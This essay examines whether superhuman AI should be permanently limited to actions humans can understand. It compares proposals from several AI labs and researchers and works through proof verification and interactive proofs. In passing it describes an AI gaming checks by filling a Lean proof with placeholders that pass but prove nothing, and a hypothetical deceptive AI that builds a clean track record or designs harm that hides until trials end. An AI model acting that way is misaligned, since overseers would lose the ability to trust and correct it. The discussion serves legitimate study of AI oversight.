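# Should superhuman AI be limited forever to actions humans can understand?

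## The proposed rule and a worked example

Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Present systems do so only at some. In September 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman called models "superhuman" in some capabilities, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). If someone builds a fully superhuman AI, people will have to decide what to let it do. One option is the understandability rule, under which an AI may carry out only actions whose workings and consequences humans can understand beforehand.

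The permanent restriction is the same rule with no expiry date and no condition that would end it. It would apply no matter how well the AI behaved or how good the tools for checking it became. Few writers defend so strict a version, and OpenAI itself asks for limits that can be raised.

Alignment is the match between what an AI aims at and what the people it serves want or should want. Human oversight is people's ability to see what an AI is doing and to correct or stop it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, posted on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. On their view, a well-aligned AI could still need a rule about understanding, even though it would already be trying to do the right thing. A year earlier, the company had said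 that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them, as Das (2025) reported in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*.

### Genies and sovereigns

How much oversight people keep depends partly on the kind of AI they build. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished a genie from a sovereign. A genie receives a high-level command, carries it out and waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world and pursue broad, possibly very long-range objectives. In her reading-group notes *Superintelligence 15* (2014), Katja Grace pointed out that an AI doing an ordinary office job on its own judgement would also count as a sovereign.

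Bostrom saw no sharp distinction between genies and sovereigns, and either could have what he called a preview, in which the AI describes what it will do before doing it. The understandability rule makes the preview compulsory and requires that people be able to follow it. A large plan has far more consequences than anyone can take in, so the AI has to summarise, and Grace observed that a summary helps only if it draws attention to the features people would object to. An AI that is wrong about human values, and does not know where, cannot pick out those features.

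The rule could bind either kind of system. A genie breaks it by carrying out an order through a method nobody can understand. A sovereign can act on its own initiative and still follow the rule, as long as people could have understood each action beforehand. The rule excludes most versions of a handover, which means giving AI systems lasting authority over the direction of human affairs. An essay from the research group Forethought argues for handing decisions to philosophically reflective AIs, partly because they would be less likely than humans to make terrible moral errors.

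### Why the question arises

People want a superhuman AI because it could find plans they would never find themselves, but they won't be able to understand some of those plans. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, illustrates this with someone in the 11th century who wants a cooler house. That person could understand a scheme for running cold river water over nearby surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner without an explanation or demonstration, because they wouldn't know the facts that make the machine work.

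The illustration works only if nobody explains anything to the medieval householder. A patient teacher could presumably get him to grasp why a compressed gas gives off heat, so the gap is one of knowledge, which can be taught. It is much less clear that every gap between people and a superhuman AI would be of this kind. *Strong uncontainability*, a related entry on the forum LessWrong, gives two reasons for pessimism. The first is that some domains, including human psychology, are complicated and only partly known, and past discoveries of how to exploit them have often come as a surprise. The second is that people in the 10th century could not have contained people from the 20th, though both had the same kind of brain. Neither reason applies to tic-tac-toe, as the entry acknowledges, because no amount of intelligence yields a move that an ordinary player cannot anticipate. The rule would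 therefore not hold an AI back in small, fully understood domains, but medicine and trade are not among them.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener described the problem as early as 1960, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. His main example was the checkers programs of the time, which learned from their own games. After 10 to 20 hours of training and play, such a program could beat the person who wrote it, using tactics that person had not foreseen. Wiener concluded that designers who program machines this way lose an effective understanding of many of the steps by which the machines reach their results.

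He allowed that people might "sooner or later" comprehend the behaviour of any machine they can build. But this might take longer than the machine needs to finish its task, or even generations, and criticism that comes so late is useless. To ward off disasters, people's understanding of their machines would have to grow in step with the machines' performance.

Wiener also did not think that an off switch removes the difficulty. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand up because he gets no signal about the position of his limbs. The operator can intervene but does not know when he should. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener compared such cases to old stories about literal-minded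 magic, including the sorcerer's apprentice, who makes a broom carry water and cannot make it stop. He warned that if people start a process too fast and too final to interrupt, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really desire. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026), also reads the genie tales as stories about the gap between the stated wish and the intended one, and he thinks the main change with AI is how quickly it grants the wish.

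Wiener proposed nothing like the understandability rule, and his article does not separate two worries that call for different remedies. People can make a machine wait if it acts too quickly, but if they don't understand its plan, waiting helps only if they would eventually understand it. If "sooner or later" means a week, the rule delays a good plan by a week, but if it means several generations, no one alive today would benefit from the plan.

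### Three plans for one infection

The example used throughout is a health agency facing a drug-resistant infection, one that the usual antibiotics no longer cure. The agency asks a superhuman AI to stop the infection, and the AI returns three plans.

Plan A combines known drugs in a fixed sequence. A specialist in infectious disease might never have found the sequence herself, but she can read the protocol, see why each drug comes when it does, compare the doses with published data and predict the side effects.

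Plan B is a new molecule with a proof that it meets a written safety specification, for instance that a given dose does no more than a stated amount of damage to heart, liver and kidney cells. A simple computer program that people trust has checked each line of the proof, but nobody can explain how the molecule works.

Plan C changes how farmers raise animals, what they plant and which goods cross which borders, in many countries and over many years. The AI predicts that the infection will die out as a result. No group of experts can follow the chain of causes from the new trade rules to the end of the infection, and the only support for the plan is that the AI's earlier plans succeeded.

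The rule allows Plan A and forbids Plan C. Plan B is disputed because the answer depends on which sense of "understand" the rule uses. As stated, the rule requires people to understand how a plan works as well as its consequences. Nobody understands how the molecule works, so on a strict reading the agency must reject it. Yet people wrote the specification and can read it, and the checking program gives them good reason to believe that the molecule meets it. Someone who cares mainly about consequences could accept this, while still worrying about harms the specification omits or differences between real patients and the model of the body used in the proof.

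The rule does not depend on whether people understand the AI itself. People already do not understand it. OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in September 2026 that AI is grown more than designed, and that no description people can fully understand captures its overall action. An opaque system can still produce a transparent plan, as it does with the drug sequence in Plan A. Eric Drexler (2019) argued similarly in *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI services in general can use opaque algorithms while what they do remains transparent and controllable.

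Plans B and C also differ in how much of public life they touch. In a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, calls government by AI a terrible idea but says he has mixed views on AI completing a task from end to end, such as designing a cancer drug. Designing the new molecule looks like such a task. The farming and trade plan comes close to government, and a person might reject it for that reason even if every expert could follow it.

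The rule matters only if the molecule or the trade plan might do better than the drug sequence. If Plan A cured everyone cheaply, the agency would choose it anyway and would lose nothing by following the rule.

### How the rule differs from a ban and from human approval

A ban on building superhuman AI would leave the agency with none of the three plans. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, favours not building it, because he knows of no other plan that avoids handover without being at least as doomed as handover itself. The understandability rule instead restricts what a superhuman system does once someone has built it. This makes more of the benefits available, but the rule is more fragile than a ban because people must get a system cleverer than themselves to follow it.

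OpenAI's proposal would limit how far an AI's intelligence exceeds that of people, so it is neither a ban nor the understandability rule. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the limits can increase as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grow. A limit on intelligence would not always have the same effect as a limit on actions, because an AI far above OpenAI's limit could propose something as plain as Plan A, while one well below it could find a molecule that no chemist can explain.

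A rule that humans must approve each action gives them the decision but doesn't require them to understand what they approve. Ministers impressed by the AI's record could sign Plan C without understanding any of it, which would satisfy the approval rule but break the understandability rule. The reverse can also happen. A specialist who understands Plan A might let the AI adjust doses overnight within limits she already understands, without asking her each time.

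Approving every step also takes a lot of work. In a discussion beneath Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that involving humans in every medium- or long-term decision would quickly become impractical. People would need AI advice to make those decisions well, and the advising systems would need further human decisions, which would multiply the work. He preferred an AI that predicts what people would say and consults them only occasionally. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, replied that it is plausibly much easier to build a cautious AI that does limited tasks and reports the large effects it expects, so that people can check them. Christiano's alternative would not satisfy the understandability rule, because an AI can correctly predict that people would approve a plan they do not understand.

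His complaint about workload also applies to the understandability rule if "action" means every small step. Grace noted that things could get very slow if a person had to fully understand every choice an AI made about its own internal resources. The rule is more practical if people apply it to whole plans. Some oversight already works at that scale. In July 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that reviews an agent's entire course of action, rather than single actions, for signs that the agent is getting around a constraint.

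### The arguments for the rule, and its main cost

Four arguments support the rule. The argument from legitimacy is that people who must live under a decision have a claim to reasons they can examine and contest. Nobody could give such reasons to the farmers in Plan C. The argument from self-government is that people who leave their decisions to machines lose authority over their own affairs, even if the machines are kind and competent. *The Silent Consensus* (2026), by Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, compares these people to passengers in a very nice car. The third argument is that overseers who are uncertain about an AI's values have a better chance of catching a harmful aim in a plan they can follow. The fourth is that some harms are irreversible, so a plan should be proven safe before anyone carries it out. The molecule in Plan B might meet that demand as well as the drug sequence in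 Plan A.

The main drawback of a permanent restriction is that people would never get any cures or other benefits that require plans they cannot understand.

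## What "human-understandable" can mean

The health agency cannot apply the understandability rule to its three plans until it settles what counts as understanding. People use the word for at least five things:

- Following the steps: a person can go through the plan and say what happens at each point.
- Grasping why it works: a person knows what makes the steps produce the result, well enough to say what would change if one of them were different.
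- Foreseeing the consequences: a person can predict what the plan will do, including effects that are no part of its purpose.
- Checking a certificate: the plan comes with a proof or other record that a simple, trusted procedure can check. This is a form of verification, which means establishing that a plan or claim meets a stated standard, with or without understanding why.
- Trusting a track record: a person relies on the plan because earlier plans from the same source, or earlier uses of the same remedy, turned out well.

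Certificates and track records make an action "understandable" only in a loose sense, and a strict defender of the rule would accept neither. People still often settle for them when they have nothing better. The plans compare as follows.

| | Plan A (drug sequence) | Plan B (new molecule) | Plan C (farming and trade) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the steps | Yes | Yes: make the molecule, give the dose | Yes, one measure at a time |
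| Grasping why it works | Yes | No | No |
| Foreseeing the consequences | Largely | Only for harms the specification names | No |
| Checking a certificate | None supplied | Yes | None supplied |
| Trusting a track record | The drugs' and the AI's | The AI's only | The AI's only |

Requiring readable steps is a very weak standard. Plan C may consist entirely of plain instructions, and a farmer told to plant barley instead of maize knows exactly what to do. Requiring a track record is just as weak, because the AI's record supports all three plans equally. A rule that accepted either readable steps or a track record would therefore allow all three. If the agency must understand why a plan works, it can approve only the drug sequence. A rule requiring a certificate would allow only the molecule, until somebody wrote a proof for the drug sequence.

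Knowing why something happens does not always let someone predict it either. A microbiologist can explain why bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics without being able to predict which resistant strain will appear next, or where.

### A drug that works for reasons nobody fully knows

People can also have foresight without an explanation. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem*, an essay about AI discoveries that people cannot follow, gives the example of metformin. Millions of people have taken this diabetes drug over about 70 years, and scientists still do not fully understand how it works. But doctors can predict its effect on a typical patient because they have seen how it affected earlier ones. If an AI had proposed metformin, a rule requiring people to fully understand how it works would have kept it off the market.

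The essay points out that metformin came out of a long chain of human work, from herbal medicine and chemical purification to animal studies and clinical trials, and that AI discoveries may not. It isn't obvious why the origin should matter, since metformin would have done equally well in the same trials if an AI had suggested it. The best reason I can think of concerns design.

Metformin was developed from a herb, which nobody designed to pass clinical trials. A superhuman AI with a harmful aim, however, could perhaps design a molecule that causes no harm until the trials end, and people who did not know how it worked would have little chance of noticing the danger.

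The agency could still test Plan B as companies test other drugs, starting with a few closely monitored volunteers. It can't test Plan C this way because the plan's effects depend on many countries changing at once, and a trial in one district would leave out most of what the agency needs to know.

Metformin's record also comes from the use of metformin itself, while the AI's record comes from plans other than Plan C. Suppose the AI has completed 300 plans without a serious failure. If the next plan came at random from the same pool, a statistician could say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, because a 1% rate would produce 300 plans without a serious failure only about one time in 20. But Plan C may be far larger than anything the AI has tried. An AI waiting for a plan that large before doing harm would have the same record as an honest one.

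The Asimov Press essay treats legibility as a matter of degree and proposes no limit on AI, permanent or temporary. It proposes new archives for AI findings and AI systems that would explain them. It also claims that people cannot deploy discoveries they cannot interpret. But doctors prescribe metformin without fully understanding how it works, so the claim is false unless "interpret" means only knowing what dose to give and what to expect.

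### Proofs that nobody can survey

Mathematicians have argued since the 1970s about whether to accept proofs that no one can follow from end to end. The argument began when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem in 1976. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a common border match. Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. It would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. For each arrangement, the computer showed that a map containing it could not be the smallest. The calculation took more than a thousand hours, and no person could repeat it by hand.

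The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko responded in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979). On his account, a traditional proof is convincing, formalizable in principle, and surveyable. A proof is surveyable if a mathematician can review all of it and check each step in her own mind. Nobody had done this for the four-colour proof. Mathematicians believed the unsurveyed part because they believed that a computer had run properly, which Tymoczko thought was closer to trusting an experiment than to following an argument. He concluded that accepting the theorem meant changing what "proof" means.

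Tymoczko told a story about mathematicians on Mars, one of whom, Simon, is a genius who proves many theorems in the ordinary way. Later Simon announces results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to check, and his colleagues, impressed by his record, begin to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko saw no difference in form between relying on Simon and relying on a computer. He thought the two cases differ because people have good grounds for believing that computers are reliable.

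That difference matters a great deal for the understandability rule. Simon's colleagues have only his track record to go on, and the agency is in the same position with Plan C. But other people can repeat a computer calculation with their own machines and programs. In 1997, Neil Robertson and three colleagues published a new proof of the four-colour theorem that used only 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in which proof-checking software confirmed every step. Mathematicians now have much better grounds for confidence than in 1979, though still no one checks the cases by hand. They understand the strategy, so they can explain why the theorem follows if the cases hold.

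People understood much less of the Riemann Hypothesis proof that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis says that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from a known series at the negative even numbers, lie on a single line in the plane of complex numbers. The function is closely tied to how prime numbers thin out along the number line. Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of an argument. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he chose the approach and Anthropic's model Claude supplied key steps. Alpöge conceded in a footnote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense".

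A day later, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Members of both communities had run several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. They worked on an inert copy so that any malicious code in the original files could do nothing. Lean's core is a small program called the kernel, and people have written versions of it in several programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to turn up in another. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who took part in the verification, said that mathematicians now knew the proof was correct without knowing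 what the proof was, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, down from 17.4 million, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. They also published a version meant for readers, which Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) puts at about 300,000 lines. The readable version is about four times as long as the compact one, so a limit on length would be a poor test of whether people can follow a proof. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reported that Claude wrote all the code and documentation, and that Sernau's team stressed that no mathematician had read the proof through.

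Whether people can survey a proof therefore depends partly on how much work has gone into presenting it. The understandability rule would give an AI's developers a reason to have that work done. Shortening a proof is safe because software can recheck it after every change. But if an AI simplified Plan C, it would either change the plan or leave things out of the description, and the agency could not use software to find out which omissions mattered.

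*Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that, as of December 2026, no journal had published a complete human-readable account of the proof, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said that no human yet fully understood the proof.

Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, blogging as Persiflage (2026), replied that Conrad's view belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. He asked whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, said that mathematicians had learned almost nothing from the proof so far, according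 to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. Tao's and Calegari's views are compatible, since a result can be worth having before anyone learns from it.

People can come to understand an AI's result soon after it is announced. Park (2026) recounts in *Automation Without Understanding* that in May 2026 nine mathematicians published a human version of an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős on the same day the company announced the disproof. OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann Hypothesis on 6 October, and human experts had unpacked it by 19 October, when Quanta Magazine published *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). If an explanation of Plan B took that long, the rule would delay the agency by two weeks. But nobody can say in advance whether a given plan will take two weeks or decades to understand.

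### How a weak checker can test a stronger prover

Lean's kernel has to check the whole proof. Computer scientists have also devised procedures in which a checker asks a few questions and can still catch a far more capable prover making a false claim. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson described a well-known one in the 1980s, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*.

It deals with graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs count as the same if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Small graphs are easy to compare. For example, three lines that meet at one point can't be relabelled into three lines in a row, because no point in the row has three lines. But a graph with 20 points has about 2.4 quintillion possible relabellings. There are better methods than trying them all, but no known method is guaranteed to be fast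 for every pair of large graphs.

If two graphs are the same, a prover can hand over the relabelling as a certificate, and the checker can test it line by line. If they differ, there is no relabelling to hand over, and nobody knows a short certificate that works for every such pair. The checker can ask questions instead:

1. She secretly flips a coin to pick one of the two graphs.
2. She shuffles its labels at random and shows the prover the result.
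3. The prover says which graph she started from.
4. She repeats this with a new coin flip and a new shuffle.

If the graphs differ, the shuffled copy matches only one of them, and a sufficiently powerful prover always answers correctly. If the graphs are the same, shuffled copies of the two are indistinguishable, so a cheating prover can only guess and is right half the time. Its chance of surviving 20 rounds is (1/2)^20, or 1 in 1,048,576. Superhuman intelligence would not improve those odds, because the shuffled copy contains no information about how the coin fell. The prover could cheat only by finding that out some other way.

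After 20 correct replies, the checker is confident that the graphs differ but has not learned how, because she knew the right answer to every question before she asked it.

The agency would benefit greatly from a test like this for an AI's plans. But the procedure requires an exact statement to prove, which in the graph example is that no relabelling turns one graph into the other, and questions whose answers the checker already knows. "These farming and trade rules will end the infection without serious harm" is not an exact statement until someone specifies which harms are serious, for whom and over how many years. Even then, the agency could not quiz the AI this way, because it would need copies of the world economy whose futures it already knew.

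The Riemann Hypothesis had an exact statement before it had a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reports on a project that included writing the hypothesis formally for Mathlib. According to International Business Times, two independent tools later confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code matched Mathlib's version. The people checking the proof therefore did not have to accept the prover's wording of the hypothesis.

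Park describes an automated attempt to write the Erdős disproof in Lean that failed because Lean's libraries lacked the necessary number theory. The system filled the gap with placeholders that passed Lean's checks but proved nothing. Another team completed the Lean version, but only by assuming two of the deepest results without proof. Park also warns that a valid proof can rest on false premises or answer a badly specified question. The proof for Plan B could have both problems.

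### Whose understanding counts

The rule requires that humans understand a plan but doesn't specify which humans. If it means everyone the plan affects, the agency must reject even Plan A, because most patients could not follow the pharmacology. Almost all of modern medicine would fail the same test. A milder version would require only that each patient understand what the treatment is likely to do to her, which is roughly what doctors aim for when they ask for consent. Plan A meets that requirement, and Plan B might meet it after trials. Plan C fails as long as nobody can tell a farmer what his life will be like afterwards.

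If one expert is enough, Plan A passes immediately, but approval then depends heavily on that expert's judgment. Some fields have hardly anyone to ask. The mathematician Peter Scholze turned to computer checking in 2020 because nobody else knew his subject well enough to vouch for one of his proofs, according to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*. Software confirmed the proof after half a year. A one-expert rule would also let a company search for a specialist willing to say she was convinced. The agency could require several experts who work separately and have no ties to the developer. That would make the rule harder to exploit, but it would also exclude sound plans that only one person can follow.

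An institution can understand something that none of its members understands as a whole. One commenter on the Persiflage post answered Conrad by citing the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills well over 10,000 journal pages. Mathematicians accept it, the commenter wrote, although nobody understands all of it. This works because exact statements connect the parts of a proof, so one person can use another's theorem without knowing how to prove it. The agency could similarly divide Plan A among a pharmacologist, a kidney specialist and an epidemiologist. It could also hire a specialist for each measure in Plan C. But Plan C works through how its measures affect one another across borders, which no specialist would understand. Park argues that no institution can stand behind a verdict that no human understands, which would rule out Plan C however many people the agency employed.

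Help from other AIs could widen the range of permitted plans the most, and mathematicians are already trying it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write an account of the ideas behind the Riemann proof, according to Techno-Science. A version dated 22 November ran to 265 pages and was still incomplete. Root.cz describes a 15-step outline by Rubinstein and two expositions by others, which run to 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI did much of the work on both expositions, and no independent human has reviewed either in full.

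Such an explanation is in much the same position as the proof until somebody reads it and tests what she has learned. A reasonable test is whether she can answer new questions without the AI. If an AI tutor has taught a specialist how the molecule in Plan B works, she should be able to predict, without the tutor, what the molecule will do in a patient with one kidney. If she can only repeat the tutor's answers, she is taking its word for them. It would also help if the tutor and the planner came from different developers, for the same reason that mathematicians run several kernels, since two copies of one model could easily share a mistake or an aim.

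If AI-assisted understanding counts, what the rule allows changes over time. The agency might have to refuse the molecule this year but be free to use it next year because someone has found a better way to explain it.

### Understanding for safety and for legitimacy

Safety depends most on foreseeing the consequences of an action. A certificate can be better than a human forecast for the harms its specification names, but it covers no others. Understanding why a plan works matters for safety mainly in untested conditions. A doctor who knows how the body clears a drug can expect trouble in a patient with failing kidneys, even if the trials included no such patients. Someone who understands a plan may also notice a part that serves no purpose they can identify. Readable steps let people see when an AI departs from its plan, so they can stop it. A track record is useful evidence about ordinary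 mistakes but very poor evidence about deception.

A plan needs more than a correct forecast to be legitimate. Suppose the AI supplied a flawless proof that Plan C would end the infection and leave average incomes unchanged. A farmer about to lose his export market would still not know why the burden had to fall on him, or whether another plan could have spared him. He would know even less if he had only the AI's past successes to go on. To argue about this, he or someone acting for him needs to understand why the plan works and what it will do to people in his position.

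De Toffoli and Duede make a related point about mathematics in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They value traditional proofs because people can share them, and because anyone can in principle check one without trusting someone else. Software can check a formal proof that no human can understand, but a person who relies on the result is still trusting the people who built and ran the software. A mathematician can accept that for a while because she loses only the insight she hoped for, whereas the farmer could lose his livelihood.

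Certificates leave some room for public argument, because people can read and dispute the specification before anyone proves anything. They could insist, for example, that "serious harm" include the loss of a farm. Park proposes requiring AI systems that do consequential reasoning to put the claims on which a decision depends into a form that software can check. He gives no date or condition for ending this requirement, but it is much looser than the permanent restriction, because nobody would have to understand why the claims hold. Plan B could satisfy it. The agency could defend its specification in public while admitting that no one knows how the molecule works, and patients who objected could refuse the drug. Farmers could not refuse new trade rules in the same way, so they have a stronger claim to an explanation.

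## What "permanent" can mean, and whether such a rule could last

After the health agency has decided whose understanding counts, it still needs to know how long the rule will bind it. People who want lasting limits on AI mean different things by "lasting", and whether the agency could ever use Plan B, the molecule nobody can explain, depends on which meaning is chosen.

### Four kinds of limit

A fixed ceiling would limit AI forever to actions people understand today. If pharmacologists worked out in 2040 how the molecule cures the infection, the agency still could not let an AI use it, because nobody understood it in 2026. Such a rule seems hard to justify, because it would stop later people from using AI for things they understood, without making them safer or giving them more control.

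A fixed rule with a growing permitted set keeps the same wording forever, but what it permits depends on what people understand at the time. Under this version, the agency could use the molecule from 2040. How much people lose by following the rule then depends on how fast their understanding grows. Teaching and better explanations would widen the set, and drugs, implants or genetic changes that make people cleverer might too. But implants could create a loophole. If an implant analysed a plan and gave its owner only a feeling of conviction, a company could make any plan "understandable" by fitting one person with the device. The set can also shrink. If AI takes over drug research and universities stop training pharmacologists, in fifty years there may be nobody who can follow even Plan A.

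A conditional limit ends when something specified happens, for example when independent inspectors can reliably read an AI's aims from its internal workings. That may never happen, in which case the limit would last as long as a permanent one. If the evidence did arrive, only a permanent limit would stay in force. If the condition is worded vaguely, developers can claim too early that they have met it, and opponents can go on denying it forever.

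A temporary limit applies while people build up trust in a system and is meant to end, perhaps on a set date. In practice, it differs from a conditional limit in who has to make the case. Anyone who wants to lift a conditional limit must show that the condition has been met, but when a temporary limit runs out, the people who want to keep it must argue for it and win the votes to extend it.

Only the fixed ceiling and the fixed rule are permanent restrictions.

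### Where the main proposals fall

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, comes closest to asking for a permanent limit. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he describes AI that is specialised by field, restricted in its autonomy and subordinate to people. He writes that people will have to contain and align a self-improving system "constantly, in perpetuity". Reed Albergotti's article from the same day, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (2025), paraphrases him as saying that humans need to be able to control AI in language they understand. It also reports that he would give up some capability to keep humans in control. The worry behind the language requirement is that models work internally with columns of numbers, which people cannot use to communicate.

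A demand about language is much weaker than the understandability rule, and Plan C could meet it because its instructions are plain. The demand would probably limit AI very little in medical diagnosis, one of the fields Suleyman most wants to improve. He says Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85% of the case challenges in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where human doctors reach about 20% at best. Doctors can often see why a diagnosis fits once they hear it, even if they would never have thought of it themselves.

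The evolving limits OpenAI proposed combine two of the four forms. They rise with human abilities, like the permitted set under a fixed rule, and with confidence in safeguards, like a conditional limit. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards at each capability threshold before going further. Altman and Brockman add that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control by building it, so they accept in principle that development might stop permanently at some threshold. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that they leave open how the limits would be enforced and what part governments would play.

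OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on monitorability, or how well overseers can tell from an AI's reasoning and behaviour what it is doing and why. According to NDTV Profit, Altman expects monitorability and alignment to limit progress in the near term, after which society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already supported another conditional limit in September. He wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety bars exist, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

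In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligence a likely cause of human extinction, published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, which is below outside estimates for GPT-4, released in 2023. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer. As the word "premature" suggests, the halt would last only until AI development could go ahead without catastrophic risk.

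Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, also argues against building superhuman general-purpose AI, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He wants hard limits on the computation used to train and run models, and he wants developers to build tools that people can understand and control instead. One of his main reasons is that a superhuman general system would probably be uncontrollable. That reason would no longer apply if somebody demonstrated that they could control one, so his case supports a conditional limit better than a permanent one.

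The clearest temporary limit is in Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its model Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to think and behave. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine human oversight during the current period of AI development, and promises to "aim to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases". The company is warier of giving AIs high-stakes power that people could not take back, which it calls a substantially further step and wants to avoid for now.

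| Proposal | What it limits | When the limit ends |
|---|---|---|
| Suleyman | An AI's autonomy and range | Never, for the duty to contain and align |
| OpenAI | How far AI exceeds people | Rises with safeguards and human ability |
| MIRI | Building superintelligence | When it is no longer catastrophically dangerous |
| Aguirre | Building superhuman general AI | No date; the argument rests on lack of control |
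| Anthropic | Claude's autonomy | Loosens as trust grows |

None of these limits would permanently restrict AI to actions humans can understand. Only Suleyman's is explicitly "in perpetuity", and it would let an AI carry out a plan nobody understands as long as people could still contain the AI. The others all leave some way to reduce the limits.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

If limits are to rise in steps, people need a way to measure the steps. Pachocki suggested one on 22 November 2026 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants AI developers to track perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

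A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To measure perplexity, a tester takes text that the model did not see in training and notes the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens, the calculation is:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

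Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. If a model gives the three tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, so on average it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

Pachocki published scores for OpenAI's models. The right-hand column below converts them into perplexity, assuming natural logarithms, which are the usual convention.

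| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT | about 0.99 | about 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | about 2.5 |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | about 2.1 |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 2.0 |

The whole improvement from the first ChatGPT to AI that does groundbreaking mathematics therefore corresponds to a drop from about 2.7 equally likely options to about 2.1. The test text was OpenAI's internal code, so strictly the scores measure how well each model predicts what OpenAI's programmers write.

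Pachocki favors perplexity because it stays useful when other tests don't. A benchmark that challenged GPT-3 was of little use by GPT-4, but researchers have tracked perplexity across all these models. He also thinks that surprising new abilities mostly appear as perplexity falls, whether humans or AIs did the research behind the improvement. He expects that AI could produce a rapid series of advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that monitoring will probably not keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree on a perplexity score that none of them will go below until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

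PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that OpenAI's chief scientist named no score and no date. He also did not say how anyone would measure the milestone or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). This is a serious gap in a conditional limit, because the milestone determines whether the limit lasts two years or forever.

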